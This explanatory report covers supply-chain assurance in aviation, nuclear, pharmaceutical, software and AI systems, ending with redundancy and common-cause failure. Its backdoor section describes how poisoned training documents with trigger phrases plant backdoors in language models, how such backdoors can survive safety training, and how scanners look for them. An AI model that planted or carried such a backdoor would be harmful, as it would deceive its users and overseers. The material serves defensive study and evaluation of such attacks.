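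Foundation models fit this approach poorly. An airline that put one in the cockpit could state the conditions of use for its own product, but it could not show that the developer had chosen training data to represent those conditions. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the draft third issue, EASA may allow ready-made language models for uses of limited criticality if the applicant evaluates their performance carefully. The applicant would then rely mainly on tests of the finished model, the kind of evidence learning assurance was meant to strengthen.

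## Tracing where a component came from

Evidence about a manufacturing process helps a buyer only if the part she receives came from that process. A component's provenance is the record of where it came from, who handled it and how it was made. Even an accurate record can omit something important. The relay at the Brunswick nuclear plant came from the right company and had the right part number, but it contained a chip that nobody had announced.

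### Release certificates and batch numbers

An aircraft part normally comes with an authorised release certificate. This form identifies the part, shows whether it is new or repaired, and is signed by someone whose employer a regulator has approved. Mechanics may not fit a part without the right papers, so an airline can reject one without testing it. Some parts also need a full history. Airlines must retire a turbine disc after a set number of flights, and inspection cannot show how many it has made, so they keep records that go back to the factory.

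Serial numbers also help investigators find other parts made from the same metal as one that failed, provided each number is unique. After the 1989 crash at Sioux City, the NTSB found that the engine maker's records listed two discs with the same serial number.

Drug manufacturers print a batch number on each pack. If several patients react badly to one batch, the manufacturer can recall it and leave other batches on sale. American and European rules now require a unique serial number on most packs of prescription medicine as well. In the European Union, a pharmacist scans the number before handing over the medicine, and a database shows whether the manufacturer issued it and whether another pharmacy has already used it. This check can expose a forged pack, but it can't detect a bad ingredient in a genuine one.

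### Contaminated heparin

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and hospitals give it to patients during dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and by 2007 much of the American supply started in small Chinese workshops. That winter, American patients began to have sudden drops in blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath soon after a dose.

*Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom et al., 2008) reports 152 adverse reactions in 113 patients. Every facility that reported reactions had used heparin from Baxter, but only 4% of the comparison facilities had. The investigators knew the batch number for only 54 of the reactions, presumably because many hospitals had not recorded which vial each patient received. Of those 54 reactions, 52 followed a dose from a contaminated batch. Baxter recalled nine batches in January 2008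 and almost all its heparin in February.

The contaminated heparin had passed its tests. The standard test measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting, and the contaminant, over-sulphated chondroitin sulphate, slowed clotting too. It does not occur naturally, and it was much cheaper than heparin, so the FDA suspected that someone had added it for profit. Chemists identified it by examining the structure of the molecules. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths among patients who had these reactions, although it could not show that heparin had caused each one.

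Investigators used batch numbers to trace the drug to a plant in Changzhou that made the active ingredient. The FDA had approved this plant as a supplier without inspecting it, after confusing it with another plant with a similar name. The plant's raw material had come through dealers and workshops, and nobody has publicly established who added the substance. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets the official tests, soon added tests that detect it. Those tests would detect the same substance again, but not necessarily a different one chosen to pass them, so manufacturers still need to know who supplied their raw material.

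### Forged certificates for engine parts

A small British dealer, AOG Technics, sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged release certificates between January 2019 and July 2023, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used airliner engine. The director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented colleagues to sign the paperwork. He also created false shipping records to suggest that AOG had bought parts directly from manufacturers such as the French company Safran.

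Thousands of the parts that headlines called counterfeit were second-hand parts whose papers misstated their origin and status, according to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*. Some may have been sound. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026) explains that the false records were enough to make them unairworthy, because an airline had no other way to know how much a part had been used.

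The prosecutor told the court that the forgeries were almost indistinguishable from genuine certificates. Henrys reports in *Former DJ jailed after selling £7 million of counterfeit aircraft parts* that the fraud came to light because a bolt AOG had supplied to the Portuguese airline TAP would not fit on an engine. An airline then asked Safran about a certificate, and Safran recognised it as a fake. Any customer could have checked with Safran during the previous four years, but certificates exist largely to make such checks unnecessary.

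Regulators in Britain, the United States and the European Union issued alerts, and airlines grounded aircraft while they looked for the parts. American Airlines had never bought anything directly from AOG, but it found AOG's parts in 28 engines and lost more than £21 million. Airlines and manufacturers together lost about £39.3 million over parts worth £6.9 million. Zamora pleaded guilty in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 the judge sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. The judge called the fraud a "more or less complete undermining of a regulatory framework", according to AVweb's *Fake Aircraft Parts Scheme Lands Director in Prison*.

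### What the software tools prove

Programmers have a much better defence against forged papers, the digital signature. It starts with a hash, a short number that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The publisher combines the hash with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private key. Zamora could not have imitated a digital signature from Safran the way he imitated its forms. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that the signer had any right to the key.

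A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a program, with their versions. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an American government agency formalised the idea in 2018. Its value became clear in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a package that many Java programs used to keep logs. Many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained Log4j. With a complete list, they could have searched in minutes. Like a batch number, the list helps people find a component after they learn that it is bad.

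Programmers write source code, which people can read, and during the build a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code went in, which system did the build, and the hash of the output. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google in 2021, ranks these attestations. At level 1, an attestation exists, but a developer could have written anything in it. At level 2, a separate build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the developer's build steps, so even someone who takes over the developer's account cannot easily forge the attestation.

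A buyer still has to trust the build service, but reproducible builds reduce this need. Programmers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as the time of day, so that the same source and tools always produce an identical file. Several people can then build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. If the published file matches theirs, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by corrupting all of their machines in the same way.

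### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how an attacker could do almost exactly that. He started from the fact that a compiler is itself a program, which programmers usually build with an earlier version of the same compiler.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it makes that program accept a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change. So he adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes into any compiler it compiles. He builds this version once, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every new compiler built with the installed one still contains both changes, so every new login program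 accepts his password.

Reproducible builds would not reveal the attack if everyone used the same corrupted compiler, because everyone would get the same corrupted file. David A. Wheeler worked out a remedy, called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from an unrelated group. Let $c(s, X)$ stand for the program that compiler $X$ produces from source code $s$. To check a suspect compiler $A$ with source code $s_A$, an investigator uses the unrelated compiler $T$ to build

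$$B = c(s_A, T) \qquad \text{and then} \qquad C = c(s_A, B)$$

$B$ will differ from $A$ because $T$ translates code differently. But if $A$ contains no hidden changes, $B$ should behave the same way, so $C$ should match, bit for bit, the file that $A$ produces from its own source. A mismatch would be suspicious. The method works only if builds are reproducible and $T$ does not contain the same hidden changes as $A$. A match also proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which somebody still has to read.

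### Three attacks on software

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion. While that system compiled the program, their malware replaced one source file with a malicious version, then put the original back, so anyone who read the stored source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds distributed the compromised program with its genuine signature in the spring of 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye discovered the malicious code that December while investigating a break-in to its own network.

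The backdoor in xz, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, came from one of the project's own maintainers. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. Other users, probably accomplices, pressed the tired volunteer who ran the project to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer who could publish releases. The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner take control of many servers remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to xz before the backdoor reached most users.

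When attackers published malicious versions of axios in March 2026, the tools that install packages did not require an attestation. Axios is a JavaScript package for communicating with websites, and programmers download it roughly 100 million times a week from a public library called npm. The attackers took over the lead maintainer's account and published two versions that installed a second, malicious package. Both versions were available for about three hours. Genuine releases in the main series had come from an automated build service with an attestation attached. The malicious release in that series had none, but the tools installed it anyway.

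| Would the check have raised an alarm? | SolarWinds | xz | axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature or account | No | No | No |
| Bill of materials | No | No | Perhaps: it would have listed an unfamiliar package |
| Required build attestation | Probably not: the attackers controlled the build system | Only if it tied the release to the public source code | Yes |
| Independent rebuild from the source | Yes | Only from the public source code, not the bundle that Jia Tan released | Yes |

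The qualifications in the table matter for xz. Part of the backdoor was missing from the public source code and appeared only in the bundle of files that Jia Tan released, but such bundles often contained extra files for innocent reasons, so a difference might not have worried anyone. Jia Tan could also have put everything in the public code and hoped that nobody would read it carefully. Every check of origin would then have correctly shown that the release came from the project's authorised maintainer.

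### Signing a model

A developer can sign a model's weights much as it would sign a program. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool that hashes all the files in a model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

A firm that rents access to a model receives only its answers, so it has no file to hash and must rely on the developer to say which version produced them. The investigators in the Nairobi trial never had GPT-4o's weights, so they could not have used a hash to determine which version they had tested.

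Even for someone who has the weights, provenance shows only that this is the model the developer made, not that it behaves well. The same is true of a program, but a reviewer can trace a program back to its source code and read it. Tracing a set of weights leads to a training program and a vast amount of data, which don't reveal how the model will behave.

Provenance helps buyers use other evidence about a model. If a testing institute published the hash of the weights it had tested, buyers could check that their own weights matched. If another company had trained the model further, the hash would differ, and buyers would know that the test results might no longer apply.

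### Recording the training run

Several research groups have designed bills of materials for AI. In the scheme Safronov and colleagues propose, signed records link the training data to the training program, the weights, the settings and the software that runs the model. If someone later finds a security flaw in one of the software packages, the records show which models depend on that package.

They also present the scheme as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. It is only a partial defence, because comparing hashes can reveal changes made after the developer signed the data, but not poison that was already there. Unlike the forged AOG certificates, a bill of materials for a dataset poisoned before signing would be accurate.

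For very large datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data blocks. How well this works depends on how an attacker spreads the changes. Suppose a developer signs a random 1% of the blocks, and the attacker does not know which. If the attacker alters 250 blocks, the chance that at least one of them is signed is $1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$. If the changes fit into ten blocks, the chance falls to about 10%. Safronov and colleagues also leave for future work how to withdraw the signed statements when a dataset turns out to be bad. Aviation regulators could tell airlines to remove AOG's parts, but nobody can remove a few documents from a trained model's weights in the same way. Copies of a public model may also be on thousands of computers.

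A bill of materials also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by having an independent platform do the training. A developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings, but cannot run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model by a fixed procedure, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

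Those were small jobs on a single computer, and the prototype handles only simple tasks such as sorting images into categories. Developers of large models often need to write their own training programs and intervene when something goes wrong, as Meta's researchers did with OPT-175B. Other projects, including Atlas and Laminator, use processors with a sealed area that can sign a statement of what ran inside it. This could give developers more freedom, but Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors. They also acknowledge that their own platform rejects malformed data, but that poisoned data in a valid format "will evade detection".

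### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of that text to tamper with a model. Earlier researchers had assumed the attacker would, which would have made larger models harder to attack because developers train them on more text.

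In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the phrase appeared and produce gibberish afterwards.

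The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

A developer could not find so few documents by reading a random sample. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model would have trained on roughly 155 million documents, with one poisoned document in every 620,000. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to read nearly two million documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. An automated filter could easily remove gibberish, but it would have more trouble with documents that looked normal and taught something harmful.

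Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial assistant. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic says that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safeguards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training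 developers do before release. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, rather than writing enough of it.

Safety training may not reliably remove a backdoor, however. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in already trained models and found that the backdoors could survive safety training. Searching for bad behaviour and training against it could teach a model to hide its backdoor better.

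### Searching the weights for a backdoor

If a developer's records cannot rule out a backdoor, someone has to look for one in the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner for models whose weights are public. Models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests these fragments as possible triggers, looking for unusual changes in the model's output and internal activity. The user does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

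*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports testing the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean ones. This is a strong result for a tool that starts with no clues, but 13 clean models are only enough to show that the false-alarm rate is below about one in five. A rate near that limit would be far too high for scanning a public library of thousands of models. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context rather than a fixed phrase.

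Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Their method does not depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and look for those on which the two models' internal activity differs most.

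One of their test models quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user wrote obsessively about the series. On prompts that triggered this backdoor, the difference was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 on prompts that came close to triggering it. The signal was much weaker for another backdoor, which required both a user who claimed to work for the federal government and a question about policy. The difference was 7.0 standard deviations above average on prompts that met both conditions and 3.7 on prompts that came close.

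An investigator who doesn't know the trigger needs some prompts that happen to come near it. Haselhorst and colleagues had an AI model write the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include some. That seems reasonable for a backdoor that concerns Harry Potter, but less so for one that concerns a single company's internal software.

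It may be easier to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which linear probes, like those used to detect evaluation awareness, distinguished almost perfectly between backdoored models that were about to misbehave and those behaving normally. Researchers had built the backdoors into these models for testing, so it is uncertain how well the probes would work on a model that an attacker had designed to evade them.

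Detection also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that nobody can find by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with all the weights and training data could not find the backdoor.

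*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to a class of networks with many layers. Their first layer multiplies the input by fixed numbers that are supposed to be random, compressing it from $n$ numbers to $m$. A dishonest trainer secretly chooses those numbers so that they conceal a pattern. By adding the pattern to any input, she gets a different input that the network treats as almost the same, which could let her get an image past a network meant to block it. Leaving aside smaller factors, her advantage over everyone else grows as $2^{n/m}$, while the statistical difference between the honest and the backdoored network shrinks as $\sqrt{m/n}$. If the compression is strong enough, no test of the weights can reliably tell the two apart, however much computing power the tester has.

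Today's language models do not have this structure, because developers train the first layer along with the rest and don't restrict the later layers as the proof requires. The result is still relevant to bills of materials, because the dishonest trainer uses the same data, training program and settings as an honest one. Only her choice of supposedly random numbers differs, so a record that left out how she generated them would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the backdoor. An independent training platform could presumably prevent this by generating the numbers itself.

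Bogdanov and colleagues also propose using the hidden pattern, which could also serve as a backdoor, to prove where this kind of network came from. Only the person who trained the network knows the pattern, so she can prove the network is hers by revealing it. Anyone can then check her claim by running the network on two inputs.

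## Accepting a component built for another use

A buyer may know where a component came from but want to use it for something its maker never intended. Nuclear plants do this regularly. By default they buy safety equipment from suppliers whose quality programmes meet the 18 criteria of Appendix B, but many suppliers have dropped those programmes because nuclear orders no longer justified the cost. A plant can instead take an ordinary commercial item and collect enough evidence to use it for a safety function, a process called commercial-grade dedication. American regulations require "reasonable assurance" that the item will perform that function, equivalent to the assurance an Appendix B programme would have provided.

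A specialist firm or the manufacturer can also do this work, but whoever does it must have its own Appendix B programme, according to *Plant Support Engineering* (2008) from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Tests and reviews can only confirm the quality an item already has, so some items fail them however much the buyer spends.

### From the safety function to the evidence

EPRI's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) includes the example of a digital meter that shows control-room operators a single measurement. The plant's engineers would go through four steps:

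1. They state the safety function. The meter has to show operators the right value, including after an earthquake.
2. They analyse how the meter could fail. If it goes blank, the operators will notice. If it freezes on a plausible number, they may not.
3. They choose the critical characteristics, the properties the meter must have to perform its safety function. These include its accuracy, its response time, its software version and what it shows when it loses its input signal.
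4. They set a pass mark for each critical characteristic and verify it.

Engineers can verify a characteristic in four ways. They can test and inspect the item after delivery. They can survey the supplier to check that it has written controls over that characteristic and follows them. They can send an inspector to watch the item being manufactured or tested, which suits special processes such as welding because the inspector can see work that is hidden in the finished item. Finally, they can use the performance record of the item or its supplier.

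The NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs* limits these methods. For example, a survey of a distributor is not enough unless it also covers the manufacturer. Engineers may test a sample instead of every item if they have evidence that the whole lot is uniform. The same condition lets a drug company test a hundred tablets instead of the whole batch.

A plant that replaces an item with an identical one can reuse the earlier analysis, but it still has to check the new item. "Identical" here means the supplier has not changed the design, materials or manufacturing process. The relay at Brunswick did not meet this condition, even though its part number had not changed.

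### Counterfeit parts in the 1980s

By then the NRC had been warning plants about part numbers for decades. In July 1988 it alerted them to 30 circuit breakers that the Diablo Canyon plant in California had received through a local distributor. The manufacturer, Square D, examined the breakers and found that they were old ones somebody had refurbished. Several failed Square D's electrical tests. Diablo Canyon had not intended to use them for safety functions, but NRC inspectors found more suspect equipment at other plants.

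The NRC's *Nonconforming Molded-Case Circuit Breakers* (1988) asked every plant to trace its spare breakers to their manufacturers and test any it could not trace. The manufacturers' association pointed out that testing whether a breaker can interrupt a severe short circuit destroys it, and that destroying one refurbished breaker gives no information about the next, because no controlled process made them alike. The regulator accepted that its tests were incomplete, but argued that they covered the most important properties and that plants also had back-up systems and regularly tested their installed breakers. The association was right that the tests could not show whether an individual breaker would interrupt a severe short circuit, so the NRC's argument depended on the plant's other protections.

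Generic Letter 89-02, the NRC's *Actions to Improve the Detection of Counterfeit and Fraudulently Marketed Products*, followed in March 1989. It warned that checking part numbers and certificates was not enough and urged plants to involve engineers in purchasing. It also endorsed EPRI's 1988 guidance on the four methods, with conditions. A plant could rely on a performance record alone only if the data applied directly to the critical characteristic and the intended use, and an audit had confirmed that the manufacturer controlled changes to its design, materials and process.

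The letter was advice, and plants did not have to reply. According to the NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), inspectors then found weaknesses in plants' dedication programmes in the early 1990s. The NRC explained what the existing regulations required in a second letter in 1991, and later revised the regulations to define terms such as "critical characteristic" more clearly.

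*Counterfeit and Substandard Products*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that about 64% of the country's 113 nuclear plants had installed substandard products or were suspected of having received them. NRC inspectors had found problems in the quality programmes of 12 of the 13 utilities they examined. The GAO criticised the NRC for postponing further inspections in 1990, but noted that it later resumed them. The evidence of danger was weaker. In the NRC's *Compilation of fastener testing data*, 8% to 12% of the fasteners did not meet their specifications, but the results did not indicate a safety concern.

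### When the item contains software

EPRI wrote its 1996 guideline, which the NRC endorsed the next year, because plants were replacing old instruments with digital ones. Engineers can measure a digital controller's size and response time, but they also have to verify its dependability, which includes its reliability and the quality of its design, and which they cannot measure the same way. A software error is part of the design, so every copy has it from the first day, and it may stay hidden until an unusual input triggers it.

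EPRI therefore tells engineers to judge dependability from several kinds of evidence, including how the supplier developed and tested the software, how the design handles errors, and how the product has performed in use. For many digital devices, engineers need tests, a supplier survey and a performance record together. They also have to consider what the device must not do, because commercial equipment often has functions the plant doesn't need, and an operator might switch one on by accident.

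The meter is an exception. It has one function and no software settings, so the plant can test it thoroughly. Thousands are already in service in other industries, and the design has barely changed over three generations. In EPRI's example, the plant buys three, tests them and reviews the record, but does not survey the supplier.

Approval applies to a particular version of the software and a particular use. The plant records the version and arranges for the supplier to report changes and defects. If the supplier repairs a device on site, the plant should make sure nobody installs a newer version before engineers have evaluated it. The plant may keep the old version, but if that version becomes too outdated, the supplier may no longer know how to support it.

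### Two similar arrangements

Manufacturers of medical devices also use software written for other purposes, such as ordinary operating systems. The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, calls it "software of unknown provenance". The term also covers older software without adequate development records, even if its origin is known.

The manufacturer must record the exact version and, except in the lowest-risk class, state what it needs the software to do. If a failure of the software could contribute to harm, the manufacturer must at least review any list of known faults the supplier has published. These duties resemble the first steps of dedication, but the standard does not require a survey of the supplier. The manufacturer relies more on testing the finished device and on limiting the harm if the software fails.

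In industrial control, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows a company to use operating experience to support a claim that existing software is "proven in use". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a company that wants to use an existing operating system for a demanding safety function. Its logs show about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. The target is fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, so 30 million hours without a failure would seem to be enough by the rule of three.

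Ladkin and Littlewood think such claims generally fail, because the record does not meet the conditions that the calculation assumes.

### When a usage record counts

EPRI asks for a record that is documented, sufficient, successful and relevant. Engineers need to know which versions customers used, where and for how long, and what went wrong. The functions and surroundings should also be similar to those in the planned use. To calculate a failure rate, Ladkin and Littlewood require more:

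- The software must receive the same inputs, in the same proportions, as it did before.
- Somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another fault concealed.
- One run must not affect the next, and the chance of failure must stay constant.
- No unnoticed feature of the old surroundings may have kept the software working.

They illustrate the last condition with software whose developers had tried to keep it from depending on satellite positioning. When assessors jammed the satellite signals, the software soon stopped working properly.

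Their first condition is stricter than EPRI's because it requires identical inputs. A particular combination of inputs can switch some software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Operating records usually leave maintenance out. If a new customer's equipment sometimes sends that combination by chance, the software will fail in a way that does not appear in the record.

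Such differences matter more when the required failure rate is low, because the software might fail on every unfamiliar input, just as an AI model might fail on every request of a kind that no tester tried. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, that is probably acceptable to a buyer who needs a failure rate below one in 1,000, but not to one who needs a rate below one in 10 million. EPRI's looser standard is therefore reasonable for a plant that treats the record as one piece of evidence among several, but would not support the industrial company's number.

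### Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its navigation units ran software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One calculation, which aligned the units before launch, continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had helped restart interrupted countdowns on earlier rockets but had no purpose on Ariane 5.

The calculation produced a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and the software stored it in a format that could not hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The back-up unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply.

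The engineers had identified seven numbers that might become too large and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin would keep them small enough. The inquiry board found that the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's flight path, and that nobody had tested the unit with it. The software's long, successful record was relevant only to Ariane 4.

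The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, so a patient could receive an overdose if the strong beam came on without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks to prevent this. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection, and some of that software came from earlier models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three of them.

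One of the faults could make the software miss a correction if the operator typed it within about eight seconds. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. When students entered unusual commands, the machine blew fuses, but its hardware interlocks prevented an overdose. The interlocks had made the earlier software look safer than it was. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had excluded software errors, partly because the software had been extensively tested and used on machines that treated patients.

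### A hospital and a general-purpose model

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to flag dangerous combinations of drugs. For example, a doctor might prescribe fluconazole for a fungal infection to a patient already taking warfarin, which slows clotting. Fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding. Ordinary software can look up such pairs in a database, but the hospital also wants to catch drugs that appear only in doctors' notes, such as painkillers the patient bought in a shop, so it rents a general-purpose model over the internet to read the whole chart.

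The safety function is to warn the doctor, before the first dose, of any combination on the hospital's list of dangerous ones. The model could fail by missing a combination, or by raising so many false alarms that doctors stop reading them. It might include a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago. If the connection fails, a doctor might take the absence of a warning as reassurance. The hospital could then draw up a list like this one, with invented pass marks:

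| Critical characteristic | Pass mark | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The same model version, instructions and settings that the hospital tested | The developer's word for the model; the hospital's records for the rest |
| Missed combinations | Fewer than 1 in 100 | No misses in 300 representative charts with known dangerous combinations |
| False alarms | Fewer than 1 in 20 harmless charts | Charts that pharmacists have judged harmless |
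| Loss of connection | A clear message that no check took place | Disconnect the service |
| Forbidden actions | The model cannot change a prescription | Inspect the permissions in the hospital's own software |
| Dependability | Very few failures on charts unlike those in the tests | No adequate check |

The hospital is free to test the model, and testing can provide good evidence for most of this list. A supplier survey is much harder. Nuclear plants have a similar problem because they are a small part of most commercial suppliers' markets, and EPRI suggests paying suppliers for their time. Even if the developer agreed to a survey, the hospital would need to examine how the developer controls a particular characteristic. A developer may test its model on medical questions, but it has no manufacturing step that ensures the model will recognise warfarin and fluconazole in a badly written note.

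Verification at the source comes too late because the developer has already trained the model. EPRI rules out this method for judging the quality of existing software for the same reason. The model's performance record is enormous, but the hospital can't see it. Most of the record concerns other tasks, and when the model misses a drug interaction in a conversation, the error may go unnoticed. The hospital is left with testing, which was the main evidence for EPRI's meter only because the meter had one simple function.

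If the developer replaces the model without notice and keeps its name, even the hospital's test results on the 300 charts become unreliable, because they came from a model it no longer uses. The NRC's *Possible Indications of Misrepresented Vendor Products* (1990) lists features that make a product easy to misrepresent, including the lack of a practical way to mark it and properties that are hard to see or test on delivery. A rented model has these features even if its developer is honest.

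The hospital could rerun the 300 charts every morning. This would almost certainly detect a new version that missed one dangerous combination in 20, but would have only about a 45% chance of detecting one that missed one in 500. Repeating the same charts the next day would add little because the model would probably give much the same answers. A dated version and a contract that requires notice of changes would help more. The hospital would then treat each new version as a new item and repeat the tests before using it.

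The hospital could also give the model a less demanding function. EPRI describes how a plant can add an external timer to detect when a device has failed silently, so that the plant depends less on the device. The hospital could keep its ordinary database and its pharmacists' checks, and let the model only add warnings. If the model missed a combination, the patient would be no worse off than before, as long as the pharmacists had not become less careful. The hospital would mainly have to show that the false alarms were tolerable, which it can do with its own charts.

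## Designing systems that survive a component's failure

The hospital that keeps both its database and its pharmacists' checks is using an idea common in aircraft and power plants. If engineers cannot show that a component is reliable enough, they try to design the system so that nobody gets hurt when that component fails.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

The simplest method is redundancy, which means installing more parts than the system needs. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was working out how to build computers from unreliable vacuum tubes, proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer. The combined system could then be more reliable than any one of the machines.

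Redundancy also lets engineers claim failure rates that they could never measure. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a part with a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If a second part does the same job and fails independently, the chance of losing both is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

This calculation breaks down if there are common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts. Suppose each part fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures come from a cause that disables both parts. Then

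$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000 and $\beta$ is a tenth, the first term is one in 100,000 and the second is negligible. The pair fails about a thousand times more often than simple multiplication predicts. A third part would barely help if the shared cause disabled all three. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would make the pair about ten times more reliable.

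Engineers therefore need to know $\beta$, but they can't measure it for a very reliable system, for the same reason that they can't test a single part to that level. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in ten million hours, more than 300 times as often. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent.

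### Volcanic ash and a flood

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 was flying at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when it entered a cloud of volcanic ash, which clogged and stopped all four engines. The engines restarted after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. According to Downer, a 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry had considered it practically impossible to lose all four on the same flight. Pilots had learned to treat signs of such a failure as a fault in the instruments.

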